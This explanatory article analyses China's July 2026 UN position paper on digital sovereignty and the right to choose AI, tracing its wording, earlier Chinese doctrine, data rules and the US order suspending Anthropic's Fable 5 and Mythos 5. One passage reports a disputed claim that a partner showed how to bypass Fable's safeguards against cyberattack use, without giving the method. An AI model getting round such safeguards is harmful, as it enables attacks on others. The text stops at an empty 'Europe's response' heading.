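# China's July 2026 position paper to the United Nations on digital sovereignty and AI

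## What China submitted and what the paper says

In July 2026 China submitted a short paper to the Global Mechanism, a new United Nations (UN) body on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers, networks and software). The paper is about how states should govern cyberspace as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through it. China argues that every state may choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and that no state should have to take sides. Most of the paper deals with cyberattacks, supply chains, data, the testing of AI models and who makes the rules.

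The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) that the Chinese delegation submitted the paper and that the delegation's head, the ministry's Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs, explained it to the plenary. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the paper in a three-paragraph Chinese report datelined 21 July, *中国发布《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026). The ministry posted the English text, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), on 22 July. "Digital intelligent" translates *shuzhi* (数智), a Chinese compound that covers both AI and older digital technology. Also on 22 July, the ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, answered a question about the paper from the state broadcaster CCTV, and the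 ministry published the answer in English as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on China Releasing the Position Paper* (2026).

### Position papers, the Global Mechanism and sovereignty

A position paper sets out a state's views to other states. It binds no one, including the state that wrote it. Nobody votes on it, and the UN does not endorse the contents by receiving it. When China sent its Global AI Governance Initiative to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, the cover carried a disclaimer that the views were the contributor's and not necessarily the UN's. Such papers are useful because they introduce phrases that other delegations may repeat or object to, and a few of those phrases end up in texts that all states adopt together. China has written papers of this kind before. *China's Positions on Global Digital Governance* (2023), published by the foreign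 ministry, opens with much the same complaint about a "deficit" in governance.

The Global Mechanism is the UN's first permanent forum for talks on how states use ICTs, according to the state newspaper China Daily in *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026). The General Assembly created it by resolution in late 2025. States had by then discussed the subject for more than two decades in groups with temporary mandates, according to *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The Global Mechanism covers ICTs "in the context of international security", and Xinhua's Chinese name for it translates as the UN's permanent global cybersecurity mechanism. This focus on security helps explain why China made its claims about AI in a paper about cybersecurity.

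A sovereign state holds supreme authority within its territory and is independent of other states. China used both parts of this definition in an earlier submission to the UN, *中方关于网络主权的立场* ("China's position on cyber sovereignty"), when it claimed authority over the networks, users and data on its territory. Article 2 of the UN Charter adds that the organisation is based on the "sovereign equality" of all its members, which means that every state has the same legal standing, whatever its size or power. Each has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has legal authority over another. China argued in the same submission that this principle gives every state a right to take part equally in writing international rules for cyberspace.

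Under the UN Charter, a country with no AI industry is the legal equal of the United States, but it may still depend on foreign companies for every model it uses. The Charter itself also gives states unequal powers, since five of them have a veto in the Security Council. A demand for "equal" sovereignty over AI could therefore mean that states should have the same legal right to make decisions about it, or that they should have comparable power over the technology, which is a much larger demand.

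### The diagnosis

China begins its paper by saying that AI is advancing quickly and that cybersecurity now affects every country's sovereignty, security and development. It says that a taboo on cyber warfare has been openly broken, and that AI and other new technologies have made attacks and conflicts easier to start and left critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking systems, more exposed. It also says that the supply chains of the digital industries "are deliberately severed". According to China, governance has fallen behind these changes, and it warns that the digital world may end up divided and disorderly.

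The passage contains no incident, date or culprit. China wrote that a taboo "has been openly broken" without saying who broke it. In the 2023 paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was slightly more pointed, accusing an unnamed "certain country" of using technology and trade as weapons. Even that phrase is missing in 2026. Readers who follow American export controls, which require a licence for supplying advanced chips and other technology to foreigners or forbid it, will probably assume China means the United States. The vague wording lets a delegation support the paper without accusing anyone, but it also leaves other states unable to check the charge.

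Before making its demands, China lists what it is building on. These include the "four global initiatives", President Xi Jinping's programmes on development, security, civilisation and governance, and the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. China presents both as "international consensus", though UN members negotiated only the compact.

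### The three propositions

In its first proposition, on peace, China calls cyberspace an extension of the real world and concludes that the UN Charter's principles apply there. It singles out the ban on using or threatening force, the peaceful settlement of disputes, and non-interference in other states' internal affairs, but not sovereign equality. It says states should build trust by discussing strategy with each other, settle their differences through consultation, oppose aggression by cyber means, and avoid a cyber arms race.

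The next demand, the most concrete in the paper, is that no country sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, above all the information systems on which public welfare depends. China lists energy, transport, water, finance, public services, online government and the defence industry. The sentence containing this demand is the only one in the English text that uses "shall"; everywhere else China writes "should". Treaty drafters use "shall" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. The paper binds nobody, so the difference has no legal effect, but it gives this demand more weight than the demands around it. The first proposition does not mention AI.

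The second is about digital sovereignty. China argues that all countries and peoples should share in the benefits of development, which requires closing the gap between those who have AI and other digital technology and those who lack it. States should therefore, it says, respect each other's digital sovereignty. Each may choose how to develop AI and related technology, and which AI technologies, products and services to use, in light of its own conditions. The next sentence, "No country should be forced to take sides," is the one most plainly about rivalry between great powers.

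The remaining demands in this proposition apply mainly to states that have technology to sell or withhold. China says they should judge cybersecurity questions on the facts and refrain from "over-securitization", which means treating ordinary trade and technology as threats to national security. They should not seek technological monopolies, exclusive arrangements or "digital intelligent hegemony". They should keep supply chains open, secure and stable, offer a fair and non-discriminatory environment, and help developing countries build their own capacity. China does not say that any state must sell its technology to another. The request for open supply chains comes closest to such a duty, and without one, states with a right to choose can choose only from what suppliers are willing to offer.

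China's third proposition calls for multilateralism, by which China means rule-making among governments. It says states should take seriously how AI and quantum technology may affect the security of networks and data, draw up international rules that keep pace, and balance development against security. Governments should lead, with "participation of all stakeholders", a phrase that covers companies, engineers, academics and civil society. The paper adds that private-sector governance must not replace governance by states, small groups of countries must not replace international governance, and no country may unilaterally impose its rules on others.

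The last two proposals are technical. China wants global standards for testing and assessing the risks of large models (general-purpose AI systems trained on very large amounts of data), and a system to apply those standards. It wants AI to be a "shield" for cybersecurity and not a tool of hegemony. It also wants data to move across borders under common principles that protect every country's data security. At the end of the paper, China offers to work through the Global Mechanism towards a fairer order in cyberspace. China attaches no draft text, budget or timetable to any of these proposals and assigns none of them to a particular institution.

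### Where the Chinese wording differs

Xinhua and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also described the paper in Chinese, and in two places the wording changes the meaning. One is the call for international rules. In the English paper, China asks states to "develop and formulate international cyberspace rules that keep pace with the times". Xinhua wrote in Chinese that states should formulate *new* rules (制定新的网络国际规则), while the ministry's English notice referred to an "update". An update could keep the existing rules and adjust how states apply them, whereas a call for new rules suggests that the existing ones are not enough. The English paper can be read either way. States have long disagreed on this point in UN cyber talks. Western governments have generally preferred to apply existing law and voluntary norms, while Russia and China have pressed for more.

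The other difference is in the sentence about taking sides, and here the same statement exists in both languages. In the English version of Lin Jian's remarks, no country should be "forced" to do so. The Chinese version, which the business news outlet Yicai carried in *外交部：中方向联合国提交《中国关于数智时代全球网络治理的立场文件》* (2026), uses *xiepo* (胁迫), which means to compel by threats. The ministry's English notice uses "coerced", which is closer. "Forced" is broader because a country might be forced to choose a side simply because only one supplier offers what it needs, while coercion requires someone who threatens. International lawyers also use "coercion" for what makes interference in another state's affairs unlawful. On the Chinese wording, then, China objects to pressure from other governments, and a market with few sellers would not by itself violate the principle.

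### "Equal AI sovereignty"

Late on 22 July, the Global Times reported the submission under the headline *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). The English text of the position paper does not contain the phrase "AI sovereignty" or the word "equal".

The Global Times is a daily newspaper owned by the People's Daily, the paper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and is more combative in style than its parent. People's Daily Online republishes its columns. Four days before the report on the UN paper, the Global Times editorial on the Shanghai AI conference, *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026), cast China as the source of answers on AI governance. The newspaper does not always treat the United States as an adversary in AI. In September it ran a column titled *China-US collaboration in AI not an option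 but an imperative* (2026).

The headline draws on two sentences in the second proposition. In one, China asks countries to respect each other's digital sovereignty and affirms that they all have the right to choose. The other is about taking sides. "Equal" in the headline presumably condenses "each other's" and "they all", and the narrower "AI" replaces "digital". The second change matters because "AI sovereignty" usually means a state's control over the AI it depends on. China asserts a right to choose, which a country can exercise even if it imports every model it uses and controls none of them.

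The headline also leaves out most of a document of fewer than 800 words, including all of the first proposition. The article below it is more faithful. Tao and Sun list all three propositions and report the demands on critical infrastructure, the arms race and model testing, but omit the passages on cross-border data, capacity building for developing countries and private-sector governance. In his full remarks, Lin Jian calls digital sovereignty "another important principle after cyber sovereignty", the older Chinese doctrine. The Global Times kept that sentence but cut the ones before it, which blurs his point because the word "this" in it now seems to refer to the position paper as a whole.

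The newspaper exaggerated the emphasis on digital sovereignty and the right to choose AI, but some of that emphasis came from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The position paper puts the UN Charter first, whereas the ministry's spokesperson discussed both topics before the Charter.

The article's larger departure from the paper was to present it as aimed at the United States, which the paper never names. The subheading attributes to an expert the claim that the US "weaponizes AI over other countries". Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst, told the reporters that AI should not let a few major powers or interest groups control the world, and attributed American "suppression" to anxiety that China had caught up. Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, said China had the only system truly independent of the American one. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute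 of AI law in Beijing, kept closer to the paper and described the balance between security and development as the core of China's approach.

Citing Reuters, Tao and Sun recalled that on 12 June the US administration moved to block non-US residents from Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic, and that Anthropic then suspended the models worldwide. Access returned on 1 July, three weeks before their article, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing ...". The episode illustrates why a government might want a right to choose its AI and protection against losing it. It does not show that China wrote the paper in response, and the paper does not mention it.

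China Daily, another state newspaper, instead kept the term "digital sovereignty" and wrote of China's stance on "cyber governance". It too quoted only Chinese experts who approved of the position paper, but they spoke mostly about developing countries. Zhang Xin, a law professor, expected these countries to move from receiving rules to helping write them. Xin Yanyan, of a centre for AI governance based at Fudan University, hoped that digital sovereignty would help dismantle "small yard, high fence" barriers. Biden administration officials used that phrase for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. The quoted experts came no closer than this to mentioning the United States.

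## What China means by digital sovereignty

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its notice on the position paper, described digital sovereignty as an important principle that China "now puts forward", having earlier initiated the principle of cyber sovereignty. Most of the content is older than the notice suggests. China had already told the UN that each state may choose its own digital path, and that states should not monopolise technology or cut supply chains. The new part is China's fairly narrow claim that a state may also choose the AI products it uses, and that nobody should make it take sides when it does.

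### Cyber sovereignty

China explained the older principle of cyber sovereignty in a submission to the open-ended working group on ICT security, one of the temporary UN forums that preceded the Global Mechanism. In it, China claimed four rights for every state: independence, equality, jurisdiction and defence.

Independence means that a state chooses its own path of cyber development, model of governance and public policies without outside interference. Equality is the right to take an equal part in writing international rules. Under the right of defence, a state may build up its cybersecurity and take lawful, reasonable measures within the UN Charter to protect its interests from outside infringement.

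Jurisdiction takes up the most space. China says a state may pass laws on the network facilities, users, conduct, data and information within its borders, administer those laws, and try cases about them in its courts. It also claims some authority abroad, over specific online conduct that has a "genuine and sufficient connection" with the state. It says this jurisdiction must be necessary and reasonable, and that a state may ask others for help in a spirit of restraint, comity (the courtesy by which states give effect to each other's laws) and reciprocity. Defrauding Chinese citizens from a foreign call centre would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether an exile's posts would qualify if they reach readers in China, because China does not say how strong the connection must be.

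The rights come with duties. States must not enter another state's networks without permission, spy on them or sabotage them. They must not interfere in another state's internal affairs, which for China includes supporting separatists online. They must not knowingly let others use their territory for cyber activities that harm another state's security. They must also protect the lawful rights of users at home and promote an open and free cyberspace while keeping order in it.

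China applies all this to four layers of cyberspace: the physical layer of cables and telecoms equipment, the logical layer of technical standards, the application layer of software and the information passing through it, and the social layer of users and platforms. The doctrine ends with a warning that states should not use cyber sovereignty as a pretext for politicising cybersecurity and disrupting normal infrastructure projects, or use their technological advantages to endanger global supply chains. The 2026 paper's complaints about "over-securitization" and severed supply chains can therefore be traced directly to the doctrine that digital sovereignty is supposed to follow.

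The list of rights also appears, almost word for word, in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice (Version 3.0)* (2021), by Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University and colleagues, most of them at Chinese institutions. They also discussed "digital sovereignty", but as a term that the European Union had introduced to protect its independence and competitiveness. In *数字主权与全球数字治理* ("Digital Sovereignty and Global Digital Governance"), Liao Fan (2024), a legal scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used the term for China as well. Liao defined digital sovereignty as a state's supreme jurisdiction at home and independence abroad in the digital domain, and divided it into cyber sovereignty and data sovereignty. The ministry instead presents cyber sovereignty and digital sovereignty as two principles.

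### What China added in July 2026

In its contribution to the Global Digital Compact negotiations, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in May 2023, China asked states to respect each other's cyber sovereignty as well as their right to choose their own paths of digital development in light of national conditions. The 2026 paper has nearly the same sentence, but replaces "cyber" with "digital" and adds AI.

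Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, gave the country's shortest definition of the new term on 6 July 2026, two weeks before the paper, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said that digital sovereignty means a country's right to choose AI products independently, without being coerced into taking sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Jia did not mention data, networks, or laws about what people may publish, which make up most of the doctrine of cyber sovereignty.

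| Text | What a state may choose | What China asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Position on cyber sovereignty | Its path of cyber development, model of governance and public policies | Not to interfere, block important network resources or endanger supply chains |
| Submission of May 2023 | Its path of digital development | To recognise access to digital technology as a right, keep supply chains open and oppose monopolies |
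| Jia Guide, 6 July 2026 | AI products | Not to coerce it into taking sides |
| Position paper, July 2026 | Its path for AI and related technology, and its AI technologies, products and services | Not to force it to take sides, to keep supply chains open and not to seek monopolies |

The move from paths to products changes the role in which the state claims protection. Cyber sovereignty is mostly about the state as a regulator, with authority over what happens on its territory. In the 2026 paper the state is also a customer, and China wants other governments not to interfere with a state's purchases. In 2023, China asked governments to support enterprises in choosing ICT products on business grounds. Now "countries" make the choice, and China does not say whether that means only governments or also a country's companies and people.

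The 2026 paper also drops the claim, made in China's 2023 submission, that access to digital technologies, products and services is the "inalienable legitimate right" of all states. A right of access is stronger than a right to choose because it implies that someone must supply the goods. China has not explained the omission. One possible reason is that China itself restricts some technology exports, and a general right of access would apply to those too.

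The 2026 paper also leaves out the duties China had earlier proposed for suppliers of AI, though they would have fitted well beside a buyer's right to choose. In its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023), China asked those who provide AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty, obey their laws and accept their jurisdiction. It also opposed using a lead in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's social system.

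China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not define digital sovereignty in the paper. It asks countries to respect digital sovereignty and affirms their right to choose, but links the two only with "and", so that right could be all the term means or only part of it. The ministry does not mention cyber sovereignty, so it is unclear whether digital sovereignty includes the rights of jurisdiction and defence attached to the older term. It also does not say what counts as forcing a country to take sides.

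The right to choose can also conflict with China's request for a non-discriminatory environment. A government that bans Chinese AI from its ministries on security grounds has chosen its technology in light of its own conditions, but China could still accuse it of over-securitisation. A definition would have to specify which principle prevails.

China has kept using the term without settling this. On 19 August, according to Reuters' *China urges respect for digital sovereignty in AI race* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian used it after a report that the United States would ask countries to pick a side in AI. Lin said that China opposed taking sides and forming camps. So far, China has used the term mainly to object to American pressure.

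### What "equal" can mean

The "equal" in the Global Times's headline could mean equal legal standing, equal power over the technology, or an equal say in making the rules. A state can have one of these without the others. A state with no AI specialists to send to New York has the same seat as every other state but may have little influence over the rules, and a state with many specialists may still have no data centres.

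In its position on cyber sovereignty, China explicitly claims equal standing and an equal say, and adds that each state has a duty to treat the others as equals. In the 2023 submission, China applied the idea of an equal say to the internet's basic resources, asserting that states have a right to take part as equals in managing and distributing them.

Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, gave the fullest statement about AI at the UN launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 25 September 2025. The first of the five principles in his speech, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma 2025), was sovereign equality. He said that all countries have the right to develop AI and are entitled to take part in its development and governance, contribute to decisions, and benefit from the results "on an equal footing". He added that developing countries deserve more representation,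 and that AI governance cannot belong exclusively to wealthy nations.

The ministry condensed this in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025) to "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits". The summary goes further than Ma's speech. Benefiting on an equal footing could mean that no country is shut out, whereas equal benefits, read literally, would require comparing what each country gets from AI and making up the difference. Nothing in the speech suggests such a scheme. Its practical offers were training programmes, cooperation projects and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed that July.

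None of these texts claims that states have, or should have, equal capability. In the July paper, China promises even less equality than Ma did. It asks for a "more just, equitable, and effective" order and for help to developing countries, but "equitable" means fair, and a fair order can leave countries with very different amounts of computing power. The headline "equal AI sovereignty" fits Ma's speech better than the paper.

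Chinese scholars do discuss capability, under the term "sovereign AI". Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, define this as state-led governance of AI, in which the state balances industrial growth against security at home and seeks strategic autonomy and influence abroad. They studied Brazil and Indonesia and concluded that the strategy helps countries in the Global South become technologically autonomous, protect their security and gain a greater say. They say China contributes by combining open-source AI with deployment on local systems. This would offer more to a country worried about depending on foreign AI than a right to choose among suppliers, but China did not include it in its position paper.

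### Data flows and state authority over data

China's call for common principles on cross-border data matters for the choice of AI because ordinary AI use constantly sends data across borders. A hospital that sends patient records to a model on a foreign server is exporting them, so rules on data exports help determine which AI it can use.

China's 2023 submission said that data should flow freely "in an orderly manner and in accordance with the law". Each state writes that law, so it keeps the authority over data that China claims under cyber sovereignty. The submission also said that states should not obtain data located in another state through companies or individuals without that state's permission, and that police who need such data should go through judicial assistance or an international agreement. The Chinese version on the UN's website more precisely bars authorities from demanding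 the data *directly* from companies or individuals unless the other state's law allows it.

This demand conflicts with the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities order providers within their jurisdiction to hand over data they hold abroad. Liao describes the American approach as centred on the freedom of data and the European approach as centred on its protection, and treats both as ways of asserting sovereignty over data.

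China's own export rules show what orderly flow means in practice. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, a company that sends personal data abroad generally needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a certificate from an approved body, or a standard contract with the foreign recipient. The regulator relaxed these requirements in March 2024. A company that does not run critical infrastructure now needs none of the three if it exports non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. It needs the contract or the certificate for 100,000 to a million people, and the assessment for more than a million. It also needs the assessment to export sensitive data on 10,000 people or more. The regulator also exempted many everyday transfers, such as those needed for a hotel booking or an online purchase.

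"Important data" always requires the assessment. Chinese regulators use the term for data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. A separate law, the Data Security Law, forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. China therefore lets ordinary commercial data leave the country fairly easily but keeps a veto over data it considers sensitive. The July paper is compatible with this approach, since China asks for common principles without asking any state to give up its controls.

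China made a longer appeal in November 2024, urging governments to encourage the data transfers that normal business and social activity require while respecting each other's different rules. The difficult question for any global agreement is who decides which data is too sensitive to leave a country, and China has left that decision to each state. Zhang Linghan, the AI law scholar whom Tao and Sun interviewed about the position paper, acknowledged that the rules on jurisdiction and control over data still need work now that large language models have arrived.

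Liao supports the principle of data sovereignty but warns that its abuse could lead to excessive regulation and speed up the West's "digital decoupling" from China. Liao recommends a more moderate system for data exports and suggests that China consider making its own "adequacy" decisions, a term from EU law. If the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, companies can send data there without further safeguards.

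### The European Union's use of the term

Europeans used the term "digital sovereignty" years before China adopted it. Huang and colleagues quote a European Parliament paper from July 2020 that defined it as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world". The paper called for both protective mechanisms and "offensive tools" to foster innovation, including in cooperation with companies from outside the EU. The Chinese text by Huang and colleagues has "defensive tools" instead. They also link the term to "technological sovereignty", which European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2020 that Europe should regain in areas such as AI and 5G.

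Europe defines digital sovereignty as an ability, whereas China defines it as a right. Europe could have every legal right to choose its own AI and still lack digital sovereignty in the European sense if it had no competitive models or chips of its own. It would then be largely up to Europe to fix this through investment and regulation. China addresses its principle to other governments, and a state can exercise the right as long as they do not pressure it.

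The two do overlap. Liao considers the EU's emphasis on sovereignty consistent with China's long-standing position, and both the EU and China restrict data exports. Tao and Sun cite a Reuters report that European lawmakers renewed their calls for digital independence from the United States after Anthropic suspended its most advanced models worldwide in June 2026. But a European who wants independence from American technology may not want to buy Chinese technology, and the 2020 definition gives no reason to prefer it.

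### A binding rule or only a principle

In its position on cyber sovereignty, China calls sovereignty in cyberspace "a legally binding principle and rule". It argues that a state commits an internationally wrongful act if it breaks into networks on another state's territory without permission. Governments agree that sovereignty matters online, but they disagree about whether violating it is unlawful in itself.

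The United Kingdom is the best-known sceptic of a separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. It accepts that international law applies to cyberspace as it does to other state conduct, but says that any prohibition must be clearly established in that law. In a 2022 speech, the government said that the general concept of sovereignty "does not provide a sufficient or clear basis" for a specific rule on cyber conduct going beyond non-intervention. Non-intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. Britain's examples include hostile cyber operations to manipulate another state's electoral system (*National position of the United Kingdom (2021)*). The speech appears in *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*. Both documents are from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia that collects such statements.

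The African Union took the opposite view in the common position it adopted in early 2024 for its 55 member states. It treats territorial sovereignty as an obligation that applies in cyberspace, and holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters ICT infrastructure on another's territory without authorisation, with no minimum threshold of harm. Several European governments also consider sovereignty a rule. Huang and colleagues cite the Netherlands, Germany and Finland, and CCDCOE records Norway's 2021 statement that sovereignty is "also a primary rule of international law". Norway, however, considers that a breach depends on the nature of the operation, the extent of the intrusion, and its consequences.

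Suppose government hackers enter a foreign ministry's network, look around and leave without damaging anything. Under the African Union's position, and apparently under China's, they have broken international law. Norway's answer would depend on the details of the operation. The United Kingdom would consider the intrusion lawful unless it broke some other rule of international law, for example by coercing the state concerned. The stricter view would protect countries with weak defences, at least in principle, but it would also make much espionage illegal, including any that China carries out.

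Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, recommended that states discuss how the law applies to practical examples, because they may agree more about particular operations than about whether sovereignty is a rule or a principle. In its 2022 speech *International law in future frontiers*, the British government similarly urged states to be clear about what is unlawful in the sectors most vulnerable to destructive attacks.

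Winning this argument would not give China's new principle legal force, because the dispute is about intrusions into networks, while digital sovereignty in Jia's sense is about pressure over purchases. The rule against intervention comes closer to covering such pressure. The United Kingdom bases its account of that rule on the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the court said that states must be free to choose their own political, economic, social and cultural systems. That freedom might well include a choice of AI. But in the same case the court declined to treat an American trade embargo and cuts to aid and sugar imports as a breach of the customary rule against intervention, though it found that the embargo broke a treaty between the two countries. Under that precedent, a refusal to sell AI would be hard to condemn. Threatening a country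 with exclusion unless it drops a Chinese supplier looks more like coercion, but states have not agreed on what counts as coercion.

### Censorship and surveillance

Critics object that this kind of sovereignty protects governments from criticism of how they treat their own people online, and they can cite China's own texts in support. In its position on cyber sovereignty, China says states have the power to manage and provide "guidance" of information, and to stop foreign organisations from spreading distorted facts that endanger security or public order. In its 2023 submission, China says states should prevent people from publishing material that incites subversion or secession, or rumours that disturb the economic and social order. A government can apply these categories to ordinary political opposition.

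Human Rights in China argues in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that AI extends the problem, because political requirements increasingly shape how Chinese developers design and operate AI systems. It cites a July 2026 report by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, which found such requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI. China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services already required providers to uphold "core socialist values". The organisation considers these requirements especially significant because China is also trying to shape the international rules for AI. A country that chooses a Chinese model may get some of these restrictions with it, although a buyer who can download and retrain the model may be able to remove them.

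In 2023, China said that states should respect their citizens' rights and fundamental freedoms in cyberspace, but may regulate information to protect those citizens, public order and national security. It called the right to development the "primary and basic human right", and accused other states of using human rights online as an excuse to interfere. It also opposed mass surveillance of other states. Huang and colleagues add that cyber sovereignty does not mean closing off or splitting up cyberspace.

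This reply is partly persuasive, because every government restricts some online content, and democracies also order platforms to remove material. But international human rights law requires that a restriction on expression be necessary for a legitimate aim, and China's texts contain no comparable test. China promises to protect users' "lawful" rights, so the government that writes the law decides how much protection users get. The 2023 submission objects to mass surveillance of other states, but not to a government's mass surveillance of its own population.

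The July paper has no passage on human rights, although the 2023 submission had a section on them. The UN's 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour from 2015 include respect for human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression. A right to choose AI does not conflict with that norm if citizens and companies share in the choice. But if "countries" means only governments, the principle protects a government that permits only politically approved models as much as one that wants to buy from the best supplier.

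## The right to choose AI technology without taking sides

China is mainly addressing the states whose companies supply AI when it says that every country may choose its own AI and that none should have to take sides. Their obligations depend on how broadly one reads this right. On the narrowest reading, a supplier state must not punish a country for buying from a rival. A broader reading would also bar it from discriminating among foreign buyers, and the broadest would require it to sell. In June 2026 the American government cut foreigners off from two of the world's most capable models, which conflicts with the two broader readings but probably not with the narrowest.

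### What the clauses ask of suppliers

The right to choose a path of AI development requires the least of other governments, which only have to stay out of the decision. A country may license AI companies, build a state model or keep AI out of its schools. A supplier state would violate the right only by making sales conditional on a change of policy, such as dropping the buyer's privacy rules.

A right to choose products does not necessarily oblige anyone to supply them. People have a right to marry the partner they choose, for example, but that partner may refuse. The right in China's paper works the same way, since the paper no longer includes the right of access to technology that China claimed in 2023. Under the paper, a supplier state may decline to sell its own AI but must not obstruct purchases from other suppliers.

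The sentence about taking sides limits the conditions that a supplier state can attach to a sale. It can be hard to tell pressure from an ordinary offer. If the United States lends money cheaply to countries that buy American AI, a country that declines is no worse off than before. If it threatens to cut off chips on which the country's hospitals already depend, the country loses something by refusing. Many real cases fall in between, such as refusing to license new chips to a country while a Chinese supplier remains in its network. Whether that is a threat or a withheld favour depends on whether the country had any claim to the chips, which again raises the question of whether suppliers have a duty to sell.

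China also asks states not to seek "technological monopoly or exclusionary arrangements". This would cover a government that organises its allies to shut out a rival, but not obviously one whose companies dominate a market because they make the best product. China has made this complaint before. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied 794 speeches and other texts by Chinese diplomats from 2024 and 2025, and quote objections to "small circles", decoupling and broken supply chains. They conclude that China keeps its principles deliberately vague, which limits outside scrutiny and leaves room for different policies at home. They also found that China rarely linked AI to hegemony or the West, which accounted for only 7 of the 412 overlaps they counted between AI and other themes. China's position paper mentions hegemony twice, both times in connection with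 AI.

Even the request for "open, secure and stable" supply chains does not oblige exporters to sell. They could cite the word "secure" to justify refusing, because governments usually present export controls as security measures. China separately asks for a "fact-based" view of cybersecurity, which implies that a state restricting technology should be able to point to a real danger, but the paper does not say who would check.

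For goods, trade law already goes further than China's paper. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to ban or ration exports, with exceptions that include essential security interests. China relied on these rules in its December 2022 WTO complaint against American chip controls, and the United States answered that the WTO was the wrong place to judge national security. The WTO's agreement on services mostly governs how a country treats foreign suppliers, and has few rules on whether its own companies must serve foreign customers. A country that buys chips therefore has a legal argument that a country using an AI model over the internet largely lacks.

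### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone within hours because it cannot reliably sort users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Its other models kept running.

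The order was legally a licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The requirement covered taking the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners within the United States. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from all countries.

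Both legal commentaries question whether using a model remotely counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Rozenshtein describes the order as the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Nearly 80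 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

In late June Commerce let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It then withdrew the June controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that the two models no longer needed export licences. Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

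The order did not force any country to take sides, because the United States made no demand about Chinese technology and cut off allies and rivals alike. On the narrow reading, it left the right to choose intact, although it gave everyone fewer options. It is harder to reconcile with China's call for a non-discriminatory environment, because Washington used nationality to decide who could have access. Whether it was also "over-securitization" depends on how serious the flaw was, which the public could not judge. Even Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

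The end of the controls did not end government influence over releases. An executive order of 2 June had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. The administration has not published its framework for vetting models, so a foreign buyer cannot look up the conditions under which it might lose access to one. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

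### Europe's response

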